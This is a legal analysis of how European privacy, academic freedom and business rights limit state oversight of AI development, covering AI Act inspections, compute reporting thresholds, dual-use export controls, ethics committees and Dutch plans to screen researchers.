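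A judge does not always have to approve an inspection beforehand. In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), Commission officials had inspected the German railway company's offices three times in 2011 without a warrant. The Court of Justice held that full judicial review afterwards was a sufficient safeguard. It still annulled the second and third inspections because the Commission had told its officials, before the first, about a separate complaint outside that inspection's stated subject. The officials then found documents about this complaint, which concerned a Deutsche Bahn subsidiary, and the Commission used them to justify the later inspections.

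The AI Office's new powers are similar. Under Article 75a, which the European Union added to the AI Act in July 2026, officials can enter a company's business premises, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms. They must tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the AI Office must apply for it, but the judge may check only that the coercive measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision was lawful. The AI Office may use what it learns only for the purposes of the Act.

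Article 75a's power to search offices applies mainly to AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. The Act's rules on the models themselves contain no such power. Companies often use the same engineers and servers for both. If inspectors examining a chatbot searched for evidence that the company had failed to report its latest model, a court might well annul the results, as in *Deutsche Bahn*.

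Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1971 that officials may enter business premises to look around without a warrant if they come during normal working hours and a statute sets out the purpose and scope of the visit. Opening cupboards or copying hard drives would count as a search, for which German law requires a judge's order except in urgent cases.

These relaxed rules do not cover a developer's home, even if she runs her business from it. EU competition law, for example, requires a national judge's approval before officials inspect a manager's home. A law that allowed AI inspections of private homes would have to require the same approval.

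### What a lower threshold changes

The amount of computation that triggers a duty largely determines who has to comply with it. At the rate assumed earlier of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Dividing a threshold by this hourly figure gives the number of chip-hours needed to reach it. The costs in the table are based on a rental price of €2 per chip-hour.

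| Threshold (operations) | Chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 10,000 | €13.9 million |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | 100 | €139,000 |
| 10²¹ | 694 | 1 | €1,400 |

Suppose the cloud providers in one country rent out 50,000 of these chips. Over a year, the chips can supply at most 438 million chip-hours, enough for 63 training runs of 10²⁵ operations or about 630,000 runs of 10²¹.

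Governments may still want to lower the threshold. As training methods improve, developers can get a more capable model from the same amount of computation. They can also retrain an existing model with little computation. The Commission's guidelines address part of this problem by treating a company that modifies a model as its maker if the modification takes more than a third of the original computation. Developers might also split a large run between several cloud providers to keep each part below the threshold. To detect this, the providers or the state would have to combine customer records, which would be a further interference requiring its own justification.

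A reporting duty that starts at 10²⁵ operations applies to companies that spend millions on a single training run. Reporting costs them little by comparison, and most of the information concerns a business. The size of the run also gives the state some reason to pay attention, because the most capable models tend to be among the largest. These companies are much like the German farmers, whose own conduct had given reason to observe them.

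With a threshold of 10²¹ operations, the duty would reach doctoral students, hospital statisticians, small firms and hobbyists. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on about 170 billion word fragments. Such a model would be far weaker than many that people can download for free.

A duty can be lawful even if it covers a large population. The SIM-card rule applied to practically every mobile phone user in Germany, and it was upheld because the data revealed so little. A report on what someone is training, on which data and for what purpose, reveals much more, including unpublished ideas and sometimes an interest in a particular illness or political movement. Hundreds of thousands of these reports a year would give the state a detailed picture of a whole field of research, although most of the people in it had given no cause for concern. A government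 would struggle to show that this was necessary. It could instead require full reports on the largest projects and only identity checks on customers below that level.

The burden on each person would also grow. German scientists must report changes to a field trial without delay, but a trial stays in one place and usually follows a fixed plan. People who train small models may change the data, model size or aim of the project several times a week. If each change required a new report, a court could hardly repeat the 2010 finding that the burden on research was light.

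A low threshold would also create problems with the right to silence. Under EU law, companies under investigation must hand over documents and answer factual questions, although the authorities cannot make them admit to breaking the law. Individuals have stronger protection. In *DB v Consob* (2021), a case about insider dealing, the Court of Justice held that they may refuse to give a regulator answers that could expose them to penalties of a criminal nature. If a developer working alone had to report that her model had helped someone break into a hospital network, the report might be evidence against her. A law that imposed this duty on individuals would have to stop the authorities from using their reports to punish them.

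## What does academic freedom protect, and who holds it?

A low reporting threshold would cover many university researchers, who can rely on academic freedom as well as privacy. The Charter and Germany's Basic Law each contain an article on scientific research. The Convention does not, so the European Court of Human Rights protects academics mainly through Article 10, on freedom of expression. The three texts differ in how far they cover people outside universities, which matters in AI because companies do much of the leading work.

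### The Charter and the university that left Budapest

Under Article 13 of the Charter, the arts and scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and academic freedom "shall be respected". The Court of Justice gave its fullest account of the article in *Commission v Hungary* (6 October 2020).

In 2017, Hungary changed its rules so that universities from outside the European Economic Area could keep awarding degrees only if they also taught in their home state and Hungary had a treaty on the matter with that state. The change threatened the Central European University, founded by the financier George Soros, which had American accreditation but taught in Budapest. The university could not meet the treaty condition on its own, because the Hungarian government had to sign the treaty. In 2019 it moved its American degree programmes to Vienna.

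Hungary argued that its law protected public order and shielded students from dubious providers. The Court found that Hungary had not substantiated either concern, and ruled that the law breached world trade rules, EU rules on services and the Charter. It described academic freedom as the freedom to do research, teach, pass on knowledge and express opinions. It said the right also has an institutional side, because academics need an organisation to work in. The law could deprive universities of the independent infrastructure they needed for research and teaching, even though Hungary had not told any researcher what to study.

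AI researchers need computing power at least as much as they need lecture halls. A state does not have to give every university a supercomputer. But if a ministry could withdraw a laboratory's access to computing power at will, the university could argue that this, like the treaty condition, left its research dependent on the government's goodwill.

The Charter binds member states only when they act within the scope of EU law. It applied to Hungary because Hungary had restricted services, which EU law covers. The AI Act excludes pure research, so it would not bring a national register of research projects under the Charter. Data protection law probably would, once the register contained researchers' names.

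EU legislation may soon define the right in more detail. On 2 December 2026 the Commission proposed a European Research Area Act with minimum standards for the freedom of research, according to the European Commission's *ERA ACT* page. Maassen and Palmowski (2026) explain in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom* that, under the proposal, researchers could choose their own questions and methods and draw conclusions that public authorities dislike. Authorities could not require political or ideological approval of research questions. A duty to report a project would not amount to an approval requirement, but it might come close to one if an official could reject the report. The Parliament and the Council still have to pass the proposal.

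### Three Turkish cases under the Convention

Article 10 of the Convention gives everyone the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. States may limit this freedom on much the same conditions as the right to privacy in Article 8.

In *Sorguç v Turkey* (2009), a lecturer at Istanbul Technical University handed out a paper at a conference criticising how universities appointed and promoted junior academics. He named nobody, but a colleague sued him for defamation and won damages. The Strasbourg Court found a violation of Article 10. It said academic freedom includes the freedom to criticise the institution or system one works in.

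In *Mustafa Erdoğan and Others v Turkey* (2014), a professor of constitutional law had written a journal article attacking the Turkish Constitutional Court for dissolving a political party, and three of the court's judges won damages from him. The Strasbourg Court again found a violation. It held that academics may express even controversial or unpopular views in their fields of research and expertise. The Court of Justice later drew on this passage in the Hungarian case.

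In *Kula v Turkey* (2018), a university reprimanded a professor for travelling to another city for a television discussion without its permission. This is the most relevant of the Turkish cases to monitoring because the university punished a breach of procedure rather than an opinion. The Court held that even this light penalty could discourage him from speaking, and that the Turkish courts had not given adequate reasons for upholding it. The same issue would arise if AI researchers had to report every foreign conference to a ministry and received a reprimand if they forgot.

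All three professors in the Turkish cases had said or written something in public. A developer who publishes a paper about her model is plainly imparting information too, but the cases do not settle whether Article 10 also covers unpublished experiments, such as four months of failed training runs. She could argue that it does, because a state that controls her experiments also controls what she can later publish. Article 8 would protect her notes and messages.

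Döring (2026), in *Kein Spezialfall der Meinungsfreiheit*, argues that the freedom of science needs a right of its own because science cannot be reduced to opinion. Döring criticises attempts in the United States to treat academic freedom as a branch of free speech, and a plan by the German party AfD to stop funding what it calls "agenda science". AI research supports the argument because a separate right can cover the choice of training data and failed training runs, which are not opinions.

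### The German definition of science

Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law guarantees the freedom of the arts and sciences, research and teaching. The Federal Constitutional Court interpreted this guarantee in a judgment of 29 May 1973. Lower Saxony had given students and junior staff more votes in university bodies, and almost 400 professors and lecturers complained. The court accepted that these groups could share in decisions, but required that professors have the deciding influence on research matters.

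The court defined science as anything that, in content and form, is a serious and planned attempt to find the truth. It said that people who do such work can resist any state influence on how they gain and share knowledge. In 1994 it added that research keeps this protection even if it is one-sided or wrong, but loses it if it only gives preconceived opinions the appearance of science, for example by systematically ignoring contrary evidence.

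Many rights in the Basic Law come with a clause that lets parliament restrict them by statute for any legitimate purpose. Article 5(3) has no such clause, so a restriction must protect another constitutional value, such as life, health or other people's rights. The restriction must also have a basis in statute and be proportionate.

This is less of an obstacle to AI monitoring than it sounds, because governments usually cite dangers to life and health, and the court accepted these grounds, among others, for the register of genetic engineering sites. But if a ministry wanted a compulsory register of experiments to decide which laboratories deserved industrial subsidies, supporting industry would hardly be enough to justify limiting research under the Basic Law. Article 52 of the Charter allows limits for any objective of general interest that the EU recognises, so the EU Court of Justice could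 go on to consider whether the same register was proportionate.

### Who counts as a researcher

*Academic Freedom as a Defensive Right* (Stachowiak-Kudła, Westa and colleagues, 2023) examines constitutional case law in Germany, Hungary, Poland, Portugal and Spain. It identifies 77 decisions that referred to the freedom of research or teaching, but only 23 concerned a direct violation, and 9 of those were German. These courts have therefore had few opportunities to say who holds the right, and even fewer to apply it outside a university.

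| Person | Charter, Article 13 | Convention, Article 10 | Basic Law, Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researcher | Yes | Yes, for expression | Yes |
| Student | Probably, for her own research | Yes, for expression | Yes, for her own scientific work |
| Researcher in a company | Unsettled | Yes, for expression | Widely accepted, but disputed for commissioned or secret work |
| Independent programmer | Unsettled | Yes, for expression | Yes, if the work meets the 1973 definition |

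Academic freedom protects university staff most securely. It also protects students in Germany. Stachowiak-Kudła and colleagues note that the Constitutional Court there has recognised students' right to take an active part in scientific discussion. A doctoral student who trains a model to test a hypothesis is doing research, while a first-year student who copies a model from a tutorial is exercising the freedom to study.

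Of the five constitutions, only Poland's gives the freedom of research to everyone. The German right is still broad, because the 1973 definition depends on what people do and does not mention their employer. Austria's Constitutional Court similarly extends the freedom to anyone who researches and teaches scientifically, according to *National Regulation on Processing Data for Scientific Research Purposes and Biobanking Activities*, a study of Austrian research law.

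An independent programmer in Germany might train 40 small models to test whether the order of the training texts affects how well a model does arithmetic. If she writes down her hypothesis, changes one thing at a time and records the failures, she is making a serious and planned attempt to find something out. Adjusting a chatbot to flirt more convincingly with her friends probably wouldn't count as such an attempt. An official who saw only her electricity bill or her rented processors could not tell which she was doing.

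It is unclear whether companies can rely on Article 13 of the Charter. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, a legal analysis of chatbots, notes that the Court of Justice has recognised rights for both individual researchers and research institutions. But neither Article 13 nor the case law defines research, so the private sector may or may not be included.

German scholars mostly accept that Article 5(3) can cover industrial research, but they disagree about work in which the employer chooses the question and keeps the answer secret. Those who would exclude such work argue that science deserves special protection because researchers work independently and expose their results to criticism, and that a company that hides an unwelcome safety test does neither. Others reply that a salaried chemist can look for the truth as seriously as a professor, and that universities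 also sign confidentiality agreements with sponsors. The wording of the 1973 definition supports the second view. Secrecy could still count against a company later, when a court weighs its interest in research against the danger.

A court that extended academic freedom to companies would still have to separate research from production. One team at a company may study how a model stores facts, which is research under almost any definition, while another repeats a proven training method with more processors. The second team is mainly manufacturing a product, but its work can become research if something unexpected happens and the team starts to investigate it.

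A dispute about data protection could affect the answer. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The proposal would add a definition of scientific research to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives researchers more freedom to use personal data. Wyber (2026) explains in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that the proposed definition includes technological development and allows a commercial aim if the work is also meant to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing.

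The two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file have tabled opposing definitions of research. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's broad template for research and development, whereas Marina Kaljurand's would limit research to autonomous work in the public interest. Some amendments expressly include training and testing AI systems, and others exclude this work. Science Europe's *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, published in November 2026, asks lawmakers to define research by its nature and methods instead of its expected contribution to innovation.

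A regulation cannot narrow a Charter right. But no EU law currently defines research in its binding provisions, and judges interpreting Article 13 might well look at a definition that the Parliament and the Council had recently agreed. If that definition excluded AI training, governments would quote it whenever a company claimed academic freedom.

### What companies and hobbyists have instead

Article 16 of the Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business. It covers commercial activity, contracts and competition, so an AI company can rely on it without showing that its work is scientific. The Court of Justice applied it in *Commission v Hungary* because the Central European University was also providing a service in return for fees.

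Protection for business freedom is considerably weaker. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster had bought exclusive rights to football matches, but EU law required it to let competitors show short extracts and to charge them no more than the technical cost of access. The EU Court of Justice upheld the rule and said that public authorities may intervene in business in many ways for the public interest. A company that objected to keeping records of its training runs would face the same reasoning. It would have a better case against an order to reveal a new training method to its competitors, because disclosure could destroy most of the method's commercial value.

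Companies can also rely on Article 10 of the Convention. In *Autronic v Switzerland* (1990), the Strasbourg Court let an electronics firm do so in a dispute over receiving Soviet television by satellite. States generally have more discretion to restrict commercial speech than political or scientific debate.

People who train models as a hobby gain little from Article 16 because they do not run a business. If a court also decided that their work was not research, they would have to rely on privacy, data protection and freedom of expression. Hobbyists, who have the smallest machines, could therefore have the fewest rights to rely on, while a university group doing the same experiment would have the strongest protection.

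### How monitoring affects research that remains legal

In 2020, prosecutors investigating a prisoner for membership of a foreign terrorist organisation seized a researcher's interview material. The researcher was studying Islamist radicalisation in prisons and had promised participants confidentiality. A Munich court upheld the seizure. German law protects the confidential sources of journalists and the files of doctors and lawyers, but has no equivalent rule for researchers in general.

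The researcher complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which declined to accept the case on 25 September 2023 because the complaint did not meet the procedural requirements. The seizure therefore stood, but the three judges explained why they doubted that the Munich court had given enough weight to freedom of research.

The judges treated confidentiality as part of the scientific method. People will not describe their crimes to a researcher if the recording may go to a prosecutor, so a seizure damages later studies as well as the one in progress. The judges added that the state needs such studies to prevent crime, because this research reveals offences and patterns that never reach the police. A court therefore has to weigh the value of the evidence in one prosecution against the loss of knowledge that could help prevent other crimes.

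This reasoning about research does not bind other courts, because it was not needed for the result and came in a three-judge chamber's decision not to accept a complaint, which has no binding force in later cases. German judges will still take it seriously, since the next researcher may file a complaint correctly. In Canada, a Quebec court did protect confidential interviews that University of Ottawa researchers had recorded with Luka Magnotta before his arrest for murder. *Ethics of health research with prisoners in Canada* warns that it is unclear whether other Canadian courts will follow.

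The German reasoning applies to research on AI safety. Suppose a sociologist promises anonymity to 30 engineers and interviews them about tests that their companies have hidden from regulators. Even if nobody forbids the project, engineers at the other companies will refuse to talk if a regulator can demand her recordings to build a case against one company. The regulator would then lose its best chance of learning how common hidden tests are, even though it would have evidence about one of them.

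Monitoring can also affect research that involves no interviews. A group's experiment history records which ideas it has tried and abandoned, sometimes years before it publishes. If officials can read that history at any time, researchers may avoid questions that look suspicious out of context, such as how to make a model lie, which researchers normally study to learn how to prevent lying. Under the 1973 judgment, such pressure can be an interference even if every experiment remains legal. The state may be able to justify the interference, but it has to give reasons.

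### Evidence that surveillance deters people

*Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study of Hong Kong's national security law, defines self-censorship as withholding or falsifying what one says for fear of repercussions. It notes that lawyers and journalists often discuss self-censorship, but very little large-scale research examines how it changes political discussion online. Researchers have learned more about self-censorship from people's reading habits.

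Jonathon Penney (2016) examined views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. After newspapers began publishing the Snowden documents in June 2013, views dropped suddenly, by roughly 20 to 30% depending on the estimation method, and the trend changed from rising to falling. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia, also treats the decline as a deterrent effect of the revelations.

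The sudden break and the comparison articles make it unlikely that page views fell just because terrorism was getting less news coverage, but they cannot rule out every other event of that summer. *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022) adds that the study covered only one language and too short a period to establish a lasting effect. Page views also do not show who stopped reading. The missing readers might have been students, journalists or people planning an attack, and a government would want to deter the last group.

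In a 2013 survey of more than 500 American writers, conducted by the writers' association PEN, 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Writers who worried about surveillance may have been more likely to answer, so the percentage among all American writers could be lower.

Most of the evidence from laboratories comes from biology. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its controls on dangerous pathogens and the people who work with them. *Pathogen Security* summarises a study in which Dias and colleagues counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

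| Organism | Papers per million dollars before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | −35% |

The cost per paper rose by a factor of 5.7 for anthrax, 2.3 for Ebola and 1.5 for the unregulated bacterium. If the last figure reflects general trends in research, the remaining increase is a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

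The rules cannot explain all of this. Funding grew rapidly after the attacks, and some of it may have paid for new laboratories or for vaccine work that produces few papers. *Pathogen Security* also points out that the study did not account for the kind of research funded. The total number of papers on the two pathogens increased after the rules took effect, so scientists as a group did not abandon the field. The figures are better evidence of the burden of controls than of fear of being watched.

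None of these studies looked at AI developers, and none tested a duty to report openly to a regulator. In the Wikipedia study, readers were reacting to news of secret surveillance. A court can find an interference without a measured effect. In *Kula*, it was enough that a reprimand could discourage a professor from speaking. But the size of the effect matters when judges weigh a measure's benefits against its harm.

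A government that introduced a reporting threshold could measure part of that effect. If the duty began at 10²³ operations, the government could ask cloud providers for anonymous totals of training runs that ended just below and just above that figure, before and after the law took effect. A new cluster at 9.9 × 10²² would mean that developers were shrinking their experiments to avoid reporting. Interviews could then establish whether they feared the state, wanted to keep an idea from competitors or just disliked paperwork.

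## May researchers be vetted or their results withheld for safety?

European states limit dangerous research by controlling what researchers publish and who may work in a sensitive field. Courts have rarely ruled on either. In the best-known dispute over publication, the appeal court annulled the lower court's judgment without deciding the main question.

### A duty to consider the consequences

In the 1970s the German state of Hesse added a provision to its university law requiring everyone who took part in research or teaching to consider the social consequences of scientific findings. Anyone who learned of results that, in irresponsible hands, could seriously endanger health, life or peaceful coexistence was also supposed to inform a university body. Professors challenged the law before the Federal Constitutional Court.

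On 1 March 1978, the court upheld the clause but narrowed it. The duty to consider social consequences now covered only serious consequences for interests that the constitution protects, because a duty to consider every consequence would have let a university reproach a historian for embarrassing the government. Susanne Baer, a former judge of the court, cites this decision as the source of the idea that science serves society best when it is free from notions of social usefulness and political expediency.

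The clause gave nobody the power to stop a project or a publication. A German university could probably impose a similar duty on its AI researchers, such as a duty to report a finding that makes attacks on hospital networks much easier. A general worry that AI will change society would be too broad a reason.

### An export licence for a bird-flu paper

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier and his team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. They submitted a paper to the American journal *Science*. That December, a US advisory board recommended that the team leave out key details because criminals or terrorists might use them.

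The Dutch government treated the manuscript as an export of sensitive technology and demanded a licence. Henk Bleker, the politician responsible for foreign trade, thought the government could prevent publication by refusing one, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. Fouchier regarded this as censorship. He considered sending the paper without permission but applied in April 2012, while maintaining that his work was basic science and therefore exempt, according to GBH's *bird flu scientist has applied for permit to export research* (2012). He risked up to six years in prison if he sent it without a licence. The government granted the licence within days, and *Science* published the paper in June.

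Erasmus still went to court to overturn the licence requirement, but on 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. It held that exceptions to the export rules must be interpreted strictly and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled this judgment in the summer of 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier's work was exempt. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that Erasmus had already applied for the licence and received it, so the appeal court saw no case to decide. The Dutch government felt that the litigation had vindicated its approach, but neither side gained a precedent. A researcher who wanted a clear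 answer would have to wait for a refusal, or publish without a licence and risk prosecution.

### How EU export law treats research

The Dutch demand rested on the EU regulation on dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. The current version, Regulation 2021/821, requires a licence to export listed goods, software and technology from the EU. Technology includes the information needed to develop or produce a listed item. Emailing such information to a colleague in Boston counts as an export, and so does making it available online to people outside the EU. Sending it to another EU country usually requires no licence.

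The regulation's controls on technology do not apply to information in the public domain, which it defines as information available without restrictions on its further dissemination. They also do not apply to basic scientific research, which is experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about the fundamental principles of phenomena or observable facts, and not primarily for a specific practical aim.

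Neither exemption is easy to apply to a new paper. An unpublished manuscript is not yet in the public domain, so the public-domain exemption protects people who repeat a finding but may not protect the person who first announces it. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, describes the exemption for basic research as contentious in both Europe and the United States. Many projects have both basic and practical aims. An experiment on how a virus adapts to mammals is basic research, but it may also help health authorities recognise dangerous strains in the wild. Scientists who promise such benefits in a grant application give export authorities an argument against the exemption.

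Much AI research would have a weak claim to the exemption for basic scientific research. A proof that a training procedure settles on a stable solution comes close to the definition, but a method for cutting training costs by a third has a practical aim. To restrict research that isn't exempt, a government also needs a control-list entry that covers it, and the 2025 EU list had none for training methods in general. However, Article 9 of the EU's dual-use export regulation lets member states control unlisted items for reasons of public security, so a single government could add an entry.

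### Germany's ethics committees

The bird-flu papers also led to a debate in Germany. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, recommended a law on dangerous biological research and a national commission to assess it. Parliament did not pass such a law. Instead, the country's main research funder (the DFG) and its national academy of sciences (the Leopoldina) published recommendations for all fields and set up a joint committee. They asked universities and institutes to create their own ethics committees for security-relevant research.

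A researcher is supposed to consult the local committee if a project could well produce knowledge that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The committee weighs the benefits against the risks. It may suggest a safer design, restricting access to data or leaving certain details out of the paper. As a last resort, it may advise against the project. Its opinion is usually not binding.

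More than 100 institutions have set up a committee or named a contact person, but little is known about the results. In the joint committee's surveys, many local committees reported few cases or none. There may be little dangerous research, or researchers may not recognise it or may prefer not to ask for advice. The number of cases also cannot show whether any advice prevented harm.

The committees matter legally because they are a milder measure than state review. A government that wanted to make state review compulsory would have to explain why the committees were not enough. It could point out that they consist largely of the researchers' colleagues and do not cover most companies or people who work at home.

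Stricter rules within a university can also raise constitutional problems. Some German universities have adopted "civil clauses" against research with possible military uses. Horn (2012) argues in *Wissenschaft folgt dem Freiheitsgebot* that these clauses leave less room for free research. An AI department that banned all work on autonomous drones would face the same objection, but a committee that discussed each project with the researcher would be less open to it.

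### Vetting for one job near a naval base

In 1979 Torsten Leander, a Swedish carpenter, began a temporary job at a naval museum in Karlskrona, next to a military base. He lost it after the authorities checked a secret police register and decided he was a security risk. They would not tell him what the register contained.

In *Leander v Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights held that storing information about Leander's private life and passing it on, without letting him reply, interfered with his rights under Article 8. But it found no violation. Sweden had published rules on security checks, members of parliament sat on the board that released the information, and independent officials supervised the system. The Court gave states wide discretion in choosing people for posts that matter to national security, and noted that Leander could still lead the private life he chose.

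Ten years later, the Swedish government paid him 400,000 kronor and admitted that it had had no grounds for treating him as a risk, a mistake that the safeguards accepted by the Court had not caught.

In later judgments, the Court has looked more closely at what the files contain and who can read them. In *Segerstedt-Wiberg v Sweden* (2006), it held that Sweden had violated four people's rights by continuing to store old information, mostly about their politics. In *Regner v Czech Republic* (2017), a senior defence official had lost his security clearance without seeing the evidence. The Court found, by ten votes to seven, no violation of his right to a fair trial, largely because the Czech judges could read the whole file. A vetting law for AI would therefore need at least to give a judge full access to the file.

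### The exclusion of Iranians from nuclear studies

In 2006 the UN Security Council told states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities. The Netherlands responded by barring all Iranian nationals from five nuclear sites and from parts of some master's programmes. Kernenergie in Nederland lists the sites, which included the research reactors at Delft and Petten and the power station at Borssele.

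A student, a doctoral researcher and a professor, all of Iranian origin, sued the state, as did a campaign group. They called the rule discriminatory, stigmatising, unnecessary and ineffective, according to berthub.eu's *Gerechtshof*, a press release about the case. The district court in The Hague ruled for them in February 2010, the court of appeal in April 2011 and the Supreme Court on 14 December 2012. The district court relied on the ban on discrimination in Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

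The government had a stronger argument for singling out a nationality than most governments will have in AI cases, since a binding UN resolution named Iranian nationals. It still lost, because the resolution called on states to block certain training but did not require them to exclude every Iranian from these places.

The government then kept the restriction but removed the reference to nationality. Under the revised rule, people of every nationality need an exemption to acquire the sensitive nuclear knowledge (Staatscourant, the official gazette, 2013). This removed the open discrimination, but many more people now needed permission.

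### The Dutch bill on screening researchers

A much larger Dutch plan ran into the same problem. In 2022 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, announced that the state would screen researchers and master's students in sensitive fields, mainly to stop foreign governments from acquiring Dutch knowledge. The ministry published a draft bill for consultation in April 2025.

The Dutch government's draft *Wet screening kennisveiligheid* would require anyone who wants to research, teach, study or provide technical support in a designated unit to get a decision from the minister first. The list of sensitive technologies includes machine learning, general-purpose AI and natural language processing. It excludes research into fundamental causes with no specific application in mind, but the government could lift this exclusion for particular technologies by decree.

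The minister could consider only five matters: sanctions, personal conduct, ties to a state known to be seeking the technology, criminal offences and a failure to cooperate. A potential risk would be enough for a refusal, but it would have to be based on facts. The minister would have four weeks to decide and could take four more. To limit the intrusion, institutions would put forward only their chosen candidate for a job, not the whole shortlist.

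The ministry expected 8,000 screenings a year. If each took the full four weeks, a year's candidates would wait about 615 years in total. In their joint response to the bill, *Zware lasten, schijn van veiligheid* (2025), Dutch universities objected that the ministry had not justified its figure and predicted several times as many screenings in universities alone. Research groups often share laboratories and equipment, so a university that could not separate one sensitive project from the rest might have to screen a whole department. The ministry estimated the cost to institutions at €32 million initially and €8.1 million a year after that, which the universities thought too low.

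The universities also doubted that screening would work, because a check reveals little about what someone will do if a foreign government later pressures them, and people whom the Netherlands rejected could obtain the same knowledge through a partner university elsewhere in the EU. They saw only two remaining arguments for screening: people inside a laboratory learn results before publication, and some results are never published. Both arguments are stronger for AI companies, which keep many of their best methods secret, but the bill covered universities and research institutes, not ordinary companies.

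On 11 June 2026 the current Dutch education minister, Rianne Letschert, told parliament that broad screening was not feasible. Her letter, *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), judges the plan by effectiveness, practicability and proportionality. The draft did not identify precisely enough where screening was necessary, and the state lacked experts who could judge whether a given technology was sensitive. Universities would also have had to publish lists of their sensitive units, which might have shown spies where to look. The governing parties had agreed to screen only researchers and doctoral students from outside the EU, but Letschert wrote that this restriction would not survive a legal challenge.

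Unlike the critics, the judicial division of the Council of State, which would hear all appeals against screening decisions, supported the bill's arrangements for legal protection, according to the letter. The advisory board on regulatory burdens, however, said that the ministry had not shown that the bill was workable for institutions.

The ministry is now studying a narrower version. Vox magazine's *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (2026) reports that Letschert wants a shorter list of technologies and may leave out students. She has not yet said which fields would remain. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences and the research funder NWO welcomed the change but still see risks of discrimination and harm to academic freedom. Letschert hopes to report in spring 2027 on whether the narrower version is feasible.

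Milder measures already exist, though they also affect research. According to the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science's *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026), a government advice desk has given more than 640 opinions in four years. Hundreds of collaborations and job applications did not go ahead on the advice of universities' own security teams, and some researchers feel less free. In *Kennisveiligheid*, Bergshoeff (2026) reports a warning from the research organisation RAND Europe that universities lack the knowledge to screen people without help, partly because applicants can easily embellish a CV.

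### Vetting everyone who works on training methods

To vet everyone who works on methods for training AI models, a government would first have to define that group in law. A doctoral student who adjusts the learning rate of a model for reading X-rays works on training in some sense, and so does an engineer who repairs a cooling system that makes longer training runs possible. The Dutch education inspectorate could not assess its own role under the screening bill, partly because it was unsure what "access" to a technology meant.

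The number of people vetted is a greater difficulty. Suppose the law covers 20,000 people, 10 of whom intend to pass secrets to a foreign state. If vetting identified 8 of the 10 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, officials would reject about 208 people, of whom about 200, or 96%, were harmless. Leander lost one job at a museum, but these 200 would be shut out of much of their profession, often without learning why. A court that took *Leander* as its starting point would have to consider this difference.

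The government could vet fewer people by checking only those from certain countries, but this would invite the challenge that the Iranian claimants won. Covering every nationality would avoid open discrimination but would mean checking thousands of people about whom the state has no particular concern. A better way to narrow the group is by what each person can access. If 60 people at a company can copy the weights of an unreleased model that is unusually good at cyberattacks, the state can explain why it wants to vet those 60. Their posts resemble the sensitive ones in *Leander*, and everyone else could work unchecked.

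Vetting is also poorly suited to some of the feared dangers of AI. It may reveal debts, a false CV or links to a foreign intelligence service, but it can hardly predict that a loyal researcher will make a careless mistake. An employer can refuse access to someone who fails vetting, but a person who trains models at home has no such employer, so the state would have to turn vetting into a licence to do research. In Germany, such a licence would directly limit the freedom of research, and a failed background check would be weak evidence that someone's experiments endanger life or health.

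### Reviewing papers on more efficient algorithms

A government has a serious reason to worry about efficient training methods. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about €14 million. A new method that achieved the same result with a tenth of the computation would cut the cost to about €1.4 million and bring the run below the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. One paper could therefore weaken a control based on counting operations, and nobody can recall it after publication.

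A paper on efficient training has a much looser link to harm than Fouchier's paper, which described how a particular virus could become more contagious. It might help someone build a dangerous model, but it would also help a hospital train a better model and reduce everybody's electricity bill. An official often could not judge the paper's importance, because university researchers test many methods only on small models. To find out whether the saving holds for a large model, the official might have to pay for the kind of training run that the government fears.

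Review before publication also faces stricter legal tests than a duty to report a project. The Convention does not prohibit it outright, but in *Observer and Guardian v United Kingdom* (1991), a dispute over newspaper reports about a former British intelligence officer's memoirs, the Strasbourg Court said that such restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny". It accepted the court orders against the newspapers for the period before the book was published in the United States, but not afterwards. An AI ministry would often face the same problem of restricting information that is already public, since another group may post a similar method online while officials are still reading the first paper.

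German law is stricter still. The Basic Law bans censorship, which the Federal Constitutional Court defines as requiring people to submit a work to the authorities for approval before publishing it. A general duty to submit AI papers would very probably be unconstitutional. The government could call the procedure an export control on technology, as the Dutch did, but judges would be unlikely to accept that label if officials read every paper and decided whether it could appear.

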